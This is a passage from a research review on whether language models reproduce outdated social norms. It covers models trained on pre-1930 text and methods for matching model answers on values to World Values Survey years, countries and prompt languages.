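The study mainly tested how people react to such a model. The researchers assigned 240 British and American participants to talkie or GPT-5.5. Each participant talked to the model, then predicted its verdicts on four of the sentences and its reasons for them. Before and after, they rated how much people of a century ago valued being kind and honest, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Participants evidently noticed talkie's old norms, and many questioned it about women's rights, race and homosexuality. They also knew that its text came from before 1930, and this knowledge may explain some of the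 effect.

GPT-5.5 is not an ideal comparison, because it differs from talkie in much more than the age of its text. Talkie's developers released a better one: a twin with the same architecture and training budget that learned from modern web text. Yakura and colleagues recommend it for a follow-up. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, have already compared the twins on a different task, a set of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. For each question, they checked whether the model gave the highest probability to an answer from a period text or to a wrong or anachronistic alternative:

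| Type of question | talkie, text before 1930 | Twin, modern web text |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a passage | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing for a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The twins differ mainly in their corpora, so this is the cleanest evidence that a corpus from another period changes which answers a model assigns high probability. But it measures norms only indirectly, because many of the answers are long enough for style to affect the result, and a modern model may assign a period answer low probability only because of its wording. Testing the twins on the 12 survey sentences would measure norms much better.

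### Neutral and leading prompts

A model can absorb old prejudices without showing them in most of what it writes. When Kocur gave the Polish models a stock phrase of the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia", the two larger ones continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic analysis, with invented and contradictory numbers. But the same model wrote a birth notice when the prompt was "We are informed from Warsaw that".

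Kocur then collected 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts from the larger model. A word-list search found that 320 of them (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If that sample is typical, about 1% of the neutral continuations contained prejudice (0.124 × 3/32), though three cases are too few for a precise estimate. Five modern language models used as judges on a similar set of continuations gave rates of prejudice that differed by a factor of more than six, so automated judging would not have resolved the uncertainty.

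Old norms could go unnoticed in ordinary use even when the whole corpus is old. If only a small share of the corpus were old, a test that used only neutral prompts would probably find almost nothing. Survey questions are more likely to reveal these norms because they name the subject.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian looked for old attitudes in the associations between words, as the embedding studies of dated text did. In TimeCapsule, "progress" was close to "empire", "conquest" and "dominion", while in BERT it was close to "improvement" and "machine". This fits what historians would expect of Victorian writing, but the comparison is rough because the 50 terms came from nineteenth-century writing about civilization and empire, the method reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, and the two models are of different types.

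They also asked TimeCapsule about things that did not exist in 1875. It continued a prompt about a computer with a description of an enlarged, diseased lung. Grigorian and Yaghoobian see a historically plausible chain of ideas, from calculation to medical statistics to disease. But the model is small and failed every event question, so it might just have drifted off topic, and one continuation is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

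### Old spelling and style

The Polish models provide the most precise evidence on old wording. Before 1918, printers used two spellings for many words, such as *komisya* and *komisja* ("commission"). The 1918 spelling rules made the second one standard. In Kocur's corpus, 28% of these words have the modern spelling. Under neutral prompts, the largest model used it 27% of the time, while two modern Polish base models used it 96% and 99%.

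This supports the toy example's assumption that a model reproduces the balance of its training text, but only for spelling. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 43% for the largest model.

Kocur also tried to make the modern models write in the old way. A heading that described the text as a newspaper excerpt from 1905, in the spelling of the time, had almost no effect. Placing four real passages with the old spelling before the prompt worked better. One modern model then used the modern spelling 45% of the time and the other 77%, compared with 3% for Kocur's own largest model. Given such examples, modern models can evidently produce old forms that they rarely use by default.

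Spelling counts are a more reliable test of old style than readers' judgments. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two literature scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten by TimeCapsule. One scholar recognized all the generated passages, while the other took four of them for genuine. Each also rejected four or five of the real ones. One of them thought "brick-and-mortar" in a passage by Dickens was a phrase from the 1990s. A reader's impression of whether a model's writing is dated needs checking against real text.

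### Modern models speaking from the past

Researchers would have less need to train models on text from a single period if modern models could give that period's views on request. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested GPT-4o by having it continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. Another program then estimated when each continuation was written. It dated most of GPT-4o's continuations to the 21st century, even after GPT-4o had seen 20 examples. The estimates for a much smaller model, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, closely matched the real dates.

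Fine-tuning a small version of GPT-4o on about 2,000 passages corrected the apparent dates, but that didn't make its answers convincing to experts. For a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about subjects that people understood differently a century ago. Expert readers then had to pick the genuine period text from four answers:

| Source of the answer | How often readers chose it |
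|---|---|
| Real text, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

In an earlier attempt, readers judged each answer separately and found it hard to agree. They had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric a plausible writer of 1914 would be. Even experts may therefore struggle to say whether a model's norms fit a given date.

Newer models do much better. *Chronologic* also has models write answers, which another language model compares with real period text and with weaker alternatives. On tasks such as writing a passage for a particular magazine of 1903, real text averaged 90 points, GPT-5.6 scored 72, talkie's chat version 33 and GPT-4o 26. These gaps would seem smaller to a reader, because each ten points raises the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring model's answer by only about five percentage points.

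A program that estimates when text was written usually dated GPT-6's writing to within four years of the target year the model was given. But Underwood and colleagues found that the latest models exaggerate how the past differed from the present. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become excessively pious. An old-fashioned answer from a modern model may therefore express stricter norms than any text from the period it imitates. A researcher who matched such an answer to a survey year could easily pick one that is too early.

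### Fine-tuning on top of old text

Few models in everyday use learn only from century-old text. An experiment that varies the age of the text by a few years and then adds further training is more relevant to these models. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran one in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using models of 1.5 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. They rebuilt C4, the cleaned English web corpus, from Common Crawl snapshots of different years and trained a model on each version. They then fine-tuned the models on five sets of tasks with dated examples and tested them on examples from various years.

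Models did worse when the test examples were older or newer than the pretraining text, a mismatch researchers call temporal misalignment. Substantial fine-tuning on the task did not remove the disadvantage. The problem was more severe in the larger models than in those with 20 million parameters.

This suggests that later training doesn't automatically replace what a model learned from old text. But the tasks measured performance, not values, and fine-tuning a model for one task is different from training an assistant. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning quickly changed models' stances on immigration. Post-training might preserve old knowledge but not old opinions, or the reverse.

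Longpre and colleagues found that newer web text was less toxic than older text, according to a program that scores text for insults, threats and profanity. An older corpus could make a model ruder as well as less informed. However, their comparison of text from different years doesn't show how much of that difference remains in a finished assistant.

### When only part of the corpus is old

Studies of models trained only on old text show that a model can express the norms of another period, but not how strong the effect is when old text is a small share of the corpus and the model is then post-trained. None of the studies described here both varies the share of old text and measures the model's values.

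Liu's experiments come closest, though they add later text to an old corpus rather than old text to a later one. Liu trained two models of 294 million parameters, one on a corpus that ends in 1840 and the other on the same corpus plus 34.3 million characters (2.7%) of later text. More than half of the added text was court records from after 1820. Relative surprise was 33% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820 in the first model and 16% higher in the second, so the added text removed about half of the difference.

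Adding the court records made no difference on another test, which covered courtesy names, the second names that educated people in premodern China used as adults. For people born in 1840 or later, both models picked the right courtesy name out of four 34% of the time. The court records seldom mention courtesy names. A small amount of text can evidently have a large effect on the subjects it covers and none on others.

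If norms behave similarly, the share of old text in the whole corpus matters less than its share of the text on a given subject. Suppose that 3% of a corpus comes from 2000 and the rest from 2020. In the original toy example, where acceptance of a practice rose from 20% to 60% between those years, the model's estimate would be 60 − 40 × 0.03 = 58.8%, close to the 2020 rate. But if the old text makes up 60% of the passages that discuss the practice, the estimate would be 60 − 40 × 0.6 = 36%, the acceptance rate in 2008. This could happen in a language whose recent web pages are mostly advertisements and whose writing about marriage comes mainly from older religious books.

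A direct test would be to train copies of one model on corpora with, say, 0%, 3%, 10% and 30% old text and ask each copy survey questions before and after the same post-training. The corpora would need labels for subject as well as date, to show whether a model's answers vary with the share of old text in the whole corpus or only in the text on the subject in question. Talkie, trained only on old text, and its twin, trained on modern web text, already provide the two ends of such a series.

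## Which survey year today's models resemble

Outsiders can't vary the share of old text in the corpora behind today's assistants, but they can ask a finished model about a population and check which survey year its answer resembles. Three studies have done this, and their results appear to conflict. One found that models fit the newest survey best, another that their answers match surveys 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and a third that more than half of a model's answers are closest to an earlier survey. The disagreement is partly due to how the researchers averaged their results. The method itself also causes part of the lag, because it can make even a model with no tendency to be out of date appear to match an older survey.

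### Finding the closest year

The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a survey question, without naming a year.
2. Measure the distance between the model's response distribution and the distribution in each survey wave.
3. Take the wave with the smallest distance. Its year is the model's implied year for that question and population.

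All three studies ask the models for the percentages directly. Researchers could instead use the probability that a model gives to each answer option, but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* explains that those probabilities are usually more concentrated on a few answers than real opinion is.

The usual distance is the normalized Wasserstein distance. It measures how far people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other, as a fraction of the greatest possible move. For a question with K evenly spaced answers in order, it is

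W(p, q) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ |F_p(j) − F_q(j)|,

where F_p(j) is the share of people in distribution p who chose one of the first j answers, and the sum runs from j = 1 to K − 1. Identical distributions have a distance of 0. The distance is 1 if everyone chose the first answer in one survey and the last answer in the other.

The question about army rule in Bangladesh shows how the calculation works. These are the percentages that Saha and colleagues give for the two survey years, with running totals:

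| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The differences add up to 75.6 percentage points. Four answers have three steps between them, so W = 0.756 / 3 = 0.252. That is an unusually large change. Only 390 of the 10,360 pairs of survey results in ChronoCulture differ by 0.20 or more, and 79% differ by less than 0.10.

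Suppose a model predicts 5%, 15%, 25% and 55% for the same four answers. Its distance is 0.108 from the 1996 results and 0.144 from the 2018 results, so its implied year is 1996. This model is not especially close to either survey, but it has the same implied year as a model that reproduced the 1996 results exactly.

Comparing a model with surveys from different years always yields a closest year, even if the model resembles no human population. *Cultura Ignota* (2026), a conference abstract, gives some support for that possibility. The researchers compared how people and five chatbots rate words as good or bad, powerful or weak, and lively or still. The chatbots' ratings were distinct from those of every human culture in the comparison, which covered four continents and the years 1980 to 2015. Since the chatbots' ratings date from 2026, some of the gap could reflect changes in human opinion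 after 2015.

Daryani and colleagues instead turn a model's answers to ten survey questions into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, then measure the straight-line distance from there to the country's position in each wave. Combining ten questions makes the result less dependent on any one of them. But positions on the map depend on average answers, so this method, unlike the Wasserstein distance, can't distinguish a country split evenly between "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" from one where everybody chose the middle of the scale.

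### Averages favor the newest survey

The earliest of the three studies, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 75 opinion questions that the World Values Survey asked in 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022. Its alignment score is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance, so a higher score means a closer match. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 both matched the 2017–2022 answers best. The researchers suggest two possible reasons but tested neither: the people who rate a model's answers in post-training live in the present, and the growth of mobile internet and social media has given models more text from recent years to learn from.

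The comparison covers only a few countries. For each model, the researchers kept only the countries whose answers it matched about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did. This left five to eight countries for each of five models, and too few to analyze for three others. GPT-5's six were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. Most of the countries kept are wealthy, and none is in Africa.

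The researchers judged this match by the newest wave, so the selection favors that wave. If a model matched a country's 2006 results well but its 2018 results badly, the researchers would probably have excluded that country, which is the kind that would show a lag.

The study's default prompt names no country either, and asks only how "humans may respond", so a model gives one set of answers, which the researchers compare with every country and wave. If opinion in the chosen countries happened to move toward those answers, the newest wave would fit best even if the model had learned nothing about recent opinion there.

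Daryani and colleagues avoided both problems by naming the country and choosing countries for their survey coverage, not for how well the models matched them. They asked four newer models about 40 countries and averaged ten answers to each question. For the comparison with survey waves they left out four countries whose values had hardly changed. These are the average distances in the other 36, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the center:

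| Model | Newest survey | One earlier | Two earlier | Three earlier (14 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.155 | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.256 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.227 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.257 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.316 | 0.335 |

All four models fit the newest survey best on average, and the fit gets worse as the surveys get older. This result supports the earlier study and is based on a much fairer choice of countries. Claude, though, fits the newest survey only 0.004 units better than the previous one, which is too small a difference to say which of the two it resembles more.

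### Counting countries and questions

The same data give a different result when each country gets its own implied year. The newest survey was the closest in only 13 of the 36 countries for Claude, 15 for GPT, 20 for Gemini and 21 for Qwen. On average, the implied year was 7.0 years before the country's latest survey for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini. These lags are measured from the latest survey rather than from today, so a seven-year lag in a country last surveyed in 2018 means an implied year of 2011.

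Both results can be true at once. Suppose a model's distance from the newest survey is 0.05 in country A and 0.20 in country B, and its distance from an older survey is 0.25 in A and 0.15 in B. The newest survey is closer on average, at 0.125 against 0.20, although the older survey is closer in country B. An average can therefore hide lags in individual countries, especially if the model is up to date in the countries that changed most.

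Saha and colleagues compared every question separately in every country. Their benchmark has 408 questions and 72 countries, with surveys from 1985 to 2022, and they tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B. For each model, they excluded the quarter of question–country combinations on which its undated answer was furthest from every survey year. In the rest, the newest survey was closest to the model's answer in 46–48% of cases, the oldest in 37–38%, and one in between in 16–17%.

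They conclude that undated answers don't necessarily reflect the most recent attitudes. That is a fair reading of the percentages, but a count of closest years mixes real lags with random errors. These errors have their greatest effect when researchers look at one country or one question at a time. Averaging cancels them out, but it also hides lags.

### How large a lag chance would produce

A model can only match the latest survey or an earlier one, so its lag is never negative. Random errors therefore raise the average lag instead of canceling out.

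In the original toy example, acceptance of a practice rose from 20% in 2000 to 40% in 2010 and 60% in 2020. Suppose two countries share this history and ran surveys in all three years. A model answers 45% for one country and 75% for the other, so it is 15 points too low in the first, 15 points too high in the second and right on average. Its first answer is closest to the 2010 survey, a lag of ten years, and its second is closest to the 2020 survey, a lag of zero. The average lag is therefore five years, even though the model has no overall tendency toward the past.

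A signed lag would avoid the problem. If the toy trend continued, 45% would correspond to the middle of 2012 and 75% to the middle of 2027, so the two lags would be 7.5 and −7.5 years and average zero. None of the three studies reports a signed lag.

It is possible, however, to work out how large the lag would be for a model whose answers contained no information about time. Daryani and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their list of surveys allows it. Fourteen of their 40 countries have four survey waves and 26 have three. The four countries they left out of the lag analysis all have three, which leaves 14 countries with four waves and 22 with three. If someone picked one wave per country at random, the share of countries in which it was the newest would be, on average,

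(14 × 1/4 + 22 × 1/3) / 36 = 30%,

or about 11 countries. The average lag would be 1.5 waves in countries with four waves and 1 wave in countries with three:

(14 × 1.5 + 22 × 1) / 36 = 1.19 waves.

The last row of this table comes from that calculation, and the other rows from Daryani and colleagues:

| | Countries where the newest survey is closest | Average lag in waves (95% interval) | Average lag in years |
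|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 of 36 (36%) | 0.97 (0.69–1.25) | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (42%) | 0.89 (0.61–1.19) | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 21 (58%) | 0.69 (0.39–1.03) | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20 (56%) | 0.67 (0.39–0.94) | 4.5 |
| Random choice | about 11 (30%) | 1.19 | about 8 |

The figure of about 8 years is based on survey dates from 28 of the 36 countries. Random choice would usually give a count of 6 to 16 countries, and the counts for Claude and GPT are within that range. Claude's interval for the lag in waves also includes the value expected from random choice, and GPT's ends at that value. Gemini and Qwen are clearly closer to the newest surveys than expected by chance.

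Random choice represents a model that doesn't distinguish between survey years, so doing no better than chance is hardly reassuring. A model that reflected only each country's average values over the whole period would also lag by about 1.2 waves if opinion moved steadily, because a survey from the middle would usually fit best. An up-to-date model with random errors and a slightly outdated model would both have lags between zero and the random value. All four models are in that range, so the lags alone can't show which kind they are.

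The errors are large enough to matter. The models' average distance from the newest survey ranges from 0.155 to 0.230 units. At least eight of the 36 countries, including Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands, moved less than 0.15 units per decade, so a typical error there is larger than ten years of real change.

The problem is worse for single questions. Saha and colleagues calculated a random baseline for Llama-3.3-70B. On questions with two survey years, the model's answer was closer to the newer survey in 54.6% of cases, against 50% by chance. On questions with three or more, it was closest to the newest in 36.3%, against 30.9% by chance. Weighting the two groups as their overall result implies gives about 46% against 41%. The model leans only slightly toward recent opinion, and the finding that over half of its answers match an earlier survey is close to what chance would produce.

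Many of the differences between survey years are too small for this test. When Saha and colleagues simulated two samples of 500 people from a population whose opinion hadn't changed, the typical distance between them was 0.016. Prompt wording has a larger effect. Asking Llama to imagine a nationally representative survey moved its predictions by an average of 0.069, and asking it to imagine 100 adults moved them by 0.060. Such a change could easily alter which year is closest to the model's prediction on a question where opinion had moved by 0.05.

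Questions on which opinion changed a lot are a better test, because small errors are less likely to affect the outcome. For pairs that differed by 0.20 or more, Saha and colleagues checked whether a model's predictions for the two years came within 0.10 of the survey results. All six models were more often right about only the newer year (33–41% of pairs) than about only the older one (26–31%). The prompts named the year, so these results don't give an implied year, but they suggest the models know recent opinion somewhat better than older opinion.

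### The direction of the errors

The direction of a model's errors is more informative than the closest year. In nearly all of the 40 countries, values moved toward the secular and self-expression ends of the map between the first and last surveys. A model stuck in the past should therefore place countries too far toward tradition and survival. Daryani and colleagues measured these average errors against the latest surveys, again without naming a year:

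| Model | Traditional (−) to secular (+) | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.049 | +0.043 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.046 | +0.085 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.047 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.067 | +0.118 |

Claude, GPT and Gemini err toward tradition, as would be expected from training on old text. But Claude, GPT and Qwen err toward self-expression, which is the opposite of the expected effect, and two of those three errors are larger than any of the errors toward tradition. Self-expression values include tolerance of homosexuality, one of the attitudes that changed fastest in the West, so if old text were the main influence, its effect should have been clearest on these values.

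Qwen's results are the hardest to explain by old text. Most countries were moving toward two ends of the map, and Qwen places them too far toward both. On average it is therefore ahead of them, yet its implied year is 4.7 years behind. Random errors account for some of this discrepancy. Countries where values reversed direction probably account for some more, since a placement that is too secular for such a country today may match a survey from before the reversal.

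Claude's larger lag may have a different cause. On the traditional–secular axis, its placements vary only 65% as much between countries as the real positions do. This makes secular countries look more traditional than they are and traditional countries more secular. If a secular country was still becoming more secular, placing it too close to the traditional end would match an older survey, even if the only problem was that the model had learned too little about how countries differ.

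Some of the errors could also come from models reflecting other populations' values. Daryani and colleagues listed the five countries whose answers were closest to each model's when the prompt named no country. Argentina and Uruguay were on all four lists, and the United States and Taiwan were each on three. These countries don't share a language, so the models' default picture of people in general doesn't look like a simple copy of English speakers' views.

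### Changes that models miss

A model that had learned how opinion changed should give different answers for different years. To test this, both research teams also named the year of each survey in the prompt. This hardly improved accuracy overall, but it let them compare the change in a model's answers with the actual change in opinion.

The models usually understated the change. In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, they reproduced a median of 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen) of the real distance on the map. On single questions with a very strong shift, the six models that Saha and colleagues tested reproduced only 26–40% of the change, even excluding the 10–33% of cases in which a model gave an identical answer for both years.

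The models also described change where there was almost none. Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus moved a median of 0.097 units between their first and last surveys, but 0.113 to 0.170 units in the models' answers. Saha and colleagues found a clear change in a model's predictions for 30–36% of the questions on which opinion had been stable.

Both errors could arise if a model had one fairly fixed picture of each country and adjusted it slightly in the direction most societies have moved. To test whether the models had more specific information, Daryani and colleagues compared each change in a model's account with the country's real change over the same years. They then shuffled the model's changes, so that its change from 2005 to 2012, for example, was compared with the country's change from 2012 to 2017. If the model's changes reflected only the general direction, shuffling would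 make no difference.

The match between steps, on a scale from −1 to 1, was higher in the right order than in shuffled order by 0.123 for Gemini and 0.085 for Claude. The differences for GPT and Qwen were too small to distinguish from zero. In the 14 countries with four surveys, where there are more steps to shuffle, GPT also did better in the right order, but Qwen still did not. Only Gemini's result held in every variation of the test. Qwen described more change than any other model but seems to have been the least accurate about when it took place.

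Countries that reversed direction are the hardest case. With four models and six such countries, there were 24 chances to describe a reversal. In seven, the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey. In four of those seven, it also covered at least half the real distance: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned sharply at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance.

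Even seven sharp turns don't show that the models had learned about the reversals. Two steps in random directions differ by at least 120 degrees a third of the time, which would give eight such turns in 24 attempts. The models' steps weren't random, though, since they mostly followed the general trend.

A model that misses a steady shift toward liberal values will give answers that are too traditional, but if a country has moved back toward traditional values and the model continues the earlier trend, its answers will be too liberal for the people who live there now.

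### Where the errors are largest

Models don't describe all populations equally well, and the differences are greatest where opinion has changed most. Saha and colleagues counted how often both of a model's dated predictions came within 0.10 of the survey results. On World Values Survey questions where opinion had been stable, the average across models was 71% in Western countries, 72% in the Middle East and North Africa and 73% in sub-Saharan Africa. On questions where it had shifted by 0.10 or more, the results were:

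| Region | Both years within 0.10 |
|---|---|
| Western countries | 35% |
| Latin America | 29% |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 28% |
| East Asia | 21% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 19% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 16% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 16% |

Some decline is unavoidable for a model whose answers stay fixed, because one answer can't be within 0.10 of two survey results that are more than 0.20 apart. But this doesn't explain why the decline was steeper outside the West. Differences in the size of the shifts explain little of it either, since the average shift in this group of questions was 0.154 in Western countries and 0.17 in South and Southeast Asia, though it was somewhat larger in the Middle East and North Africa, at 0.188.

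The regional gap was much smaller on questions from the International Social Survey Programme, at 30% in Western countries and 23–29% in the other regions with enough data. That program covers few poor countries, so the smaller gap may partly reflect which countries took part.

On the World Values Survey questions with larger shifts, models predicted the right direction in 75–77% of cases in Western countries and Latin America, 58% in South and Southeast Asia and only 43% in sub-Saharan Africa. Models may be predicting that every society will become more liberal, which is a good guess for the West and a worse one elsewhere. Older text about non-Western countries could make a model miss a recent change, but it wouldn't obviously make it predict the wrong direction more often than not, as happened for sub-Saharan Africa.

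The results by subject fit this alternative too. Models did best on family questions, where they predicted the right direction for 94% of the larger shifts. On democracy, social inequality and work, where opinion has no such familiar trend, they were right about half the time. Models follow changes comparatively well on family life and gender roles, which are among the subjects that people worry about most when they discuss outdated norms.

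A shortage of text alone doesn't explain the pattern. In the tests by Daryani and colleagues, four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately were Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. The researchers point out that most of these countries have official languages with substantial web text. The models were most accurate about Iran, with an average error of 0.09 units, compared with 0.40 for Thailand.

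Gaps in the surveys complicate such comparisons. Surveys in Egypt, the fifth of the least accurate countries, lacked usable answers on the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality, so its position on the map rests on 10 components instead of 13. The missing three cover the subjects on which a model might be expected to sound most out of date. Nine of the 40 countries had at least one such gap.

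### English questions about countries

All three comparisons with survey years used English prompts. Saha and colleagues asked about a named country, with wording such as "In France in 2010", then removed the year to find which year the answers implied. Daryani and colleagues asked the models to consider "adults living in" a country. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* used the English questionnaire to compare waves, and tested other prompt languages only on the newest wave.

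The models were also reporting norms, not expressing their own values, so the results are weak evidence about the advice they would give to people in those countries.

These tests estimate an implied year for a country, not for a language. In the latest World Values Survey, interviewers in Nigeria used questionnaires in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, while the models received English questions about Nigerian adults. A model could answer those from English-language news and research about Nigeria without using anything it learned from Hausa or Yoruba text. If the text in those languages was mostly old religious writing, these tests might not detect its influence.

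## Whether the same model gives older answers in some languages

If old text shapes a model's values, and some languages have older text than others, the same model should give answers typical of different years in different languages. Several research teams have asked models the same value questions in more than one language. Some compared the answers with recent surveys and others used no survey, so their results don't show which year the answers in each language best match. The results do show how much the language of a prompt affects the answers, and they help in judging whether old text or the influence of English better explains them.

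### How answers change with the language

The 2026 forum post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* describes a short test in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company scored topics from 0 to 100 by how "important and positive" they are for society. Each model gave 20 scores per topic in each of four languages. Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Both large models gave homosexuality relatively high scores when prompted in Chinese. Gender equality, democracy and free speech scored about the same in every language.

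The larger models varied more between languages than the smaller ones (average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points, against 4.2 for both smaller models), but this could be chance. Newer and larger models evidently still answer differently depending on the language. The post has no survey figures, so readers can't tell from it whether the Arabic scores are out of date.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with surveys in many more languages. They asked the model how justifiable 13 actions are, on a scale from 1 to 10, using the official questionnaires of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They averaged ten answers per question and language. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the interviews.

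The answers varied considerably between languages, but languages with similar answers often weren't related. The match with national opinion was best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The kind of error depended on the subject:

| Subject | The model's answers compared with the surveys |
|---|---|
| Civic rules, such as not cheating on taxes | Stricter than people almost everywhere, with little variation |
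| Divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to the Western range in all languages |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside the West, mixed within it |
| Political violence | Generally more accepting than people, with more variation between countries |

The paper contradicts itself about how the model errs outside the West on divorce and other questions of personal morality. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than the local population, which old text could explain. But the paper also reports that the model's answers cluster in the Western range and that Western populations are more accepting. That would make the model too permissive in most other countries, as one would expect from English influence. The second account fits the rest of the paper better.

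### Does the local language bring answers closer to local opinion?

The most favorable evidence comes from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. The researchers put 144 survey questions to eight models, first in English and then in the language of the country concerned. They chose ten countries where interviewers had used only one language: Argentina, Chile and Uruguay for Spanish, and one country each for Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Vietnamese. Switching to the local language improved the match with the latest survey in over 82% of the 240 combinations of country, model and type of prompt. These are the average scores for two of the countries, where 1 is a perfect match:

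| Type of prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five real survey results as examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

The gains from switching language were small but consistent, between 0.016 and 0.033. Switching language without naming the country helped almost exactly as much as naming the country in English, and doing both helped more than either alone.

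*LLMs and Cultural Values* contradicts this last point. The study used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, which grew out of a study of employees at an international company. Each question had four versions. Three were in the local language and asked for no particular perspective, a general human perspective, or a specific national perspective, such as a Turkish person's. The fourth asked for the same national perspective in English. With ten models, eleven languages and twelve repetitions, this produced 332,640 responses.

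Naming the nationality improved the match with the country's values more than using its language did. Doing both was no better than naming the nationality in English. Among the earlier studies that the researchers reviewed, one found generally better matches in the local language, while two found no consistent improvement.

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Once the prompt named the country, using the local language barely helped GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the first study. Its score rose from 0.895 to 0.898 for China and stayed at 0.913 for Germany. GPT-4's score for China rose more, from 0.825 to 0.872. The studies also collected answers differently. The first had models estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer, while the second had them pick a single number.

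The order of the answer options can change which prompt language appears to match real respondents better. In *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025), GPT-4o answered ten World Values Survey questions as a German respondent. With the options in their usual order, it scored 75 out of 100 for similarity to real German answers when prompted in English and 66 when prompted in German. With the order reversed, it still scored 75 in English but 81 in German. Ten questions are too few to rank the two languages reliably.

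Rystrøm and colleagues did not name a country in their prompts and used the prompt language as a proxy, because users seldom tell a chatbot where they live. They asked models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic. Another model labeled each imagined reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favor with real survey results. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, so they are useful for testing whether a model's values come from pretraining or post-training. If they come from pretraining, answers to a Danish prompt should reflect Danish values, but if they come from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should be closer to American values.

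Models that were better at a language did not reliably match its speakers' values better. Among Google's Gemma models, the more capable ones matched opinion better in all four languages, but OpenAI's models showed no such improvement outside English. When the researchers repeated topics with different wording, a model's answers agreed with one another less than random samples of survey respondents agree with each other. The consistency of a model's answers was a better predictor of how well they matched opinion than the model's language skill was.

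Opinion also differs less between countries than one might expect on this kind of measure. Most correlations between the countries in the study were between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that ranks topics roughly as Danes do will also rank them roughly as Americans do. Opinion within one country probably changes even less over a decade, so a correlation across many topics is a poor way to detect a lag.

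### Old text and English influence

Old text should pull a model's answers toward past local opinion, while English influence should pull them toward English speakers' present views. The resulting errors are in opposite directions when the local population has been moving toward English speakers' views. They are in the same direction when it has been moving away from those views or has moved past them.

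Jackson and Medvedev's survey figures include examples of both. Canada and Australia stand in for English speakers in this table:

| Question | Earlier local opinion | Latest local opinion | English speakers, latest | Error from old text | Error from English influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.74 (Canada) | Too low | Too high |
| Is divorce justifiable? Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.74 (Australia) | Slightly too low | Far too high |
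| Is obedience important in children? Pakistan | 32% | 49% | 18% (Australia) | Too low | Too low |
| Is responsibility important in children? Hong Kong | 19% | 52% | 47% (Canada) | Too low | Slightly too low |

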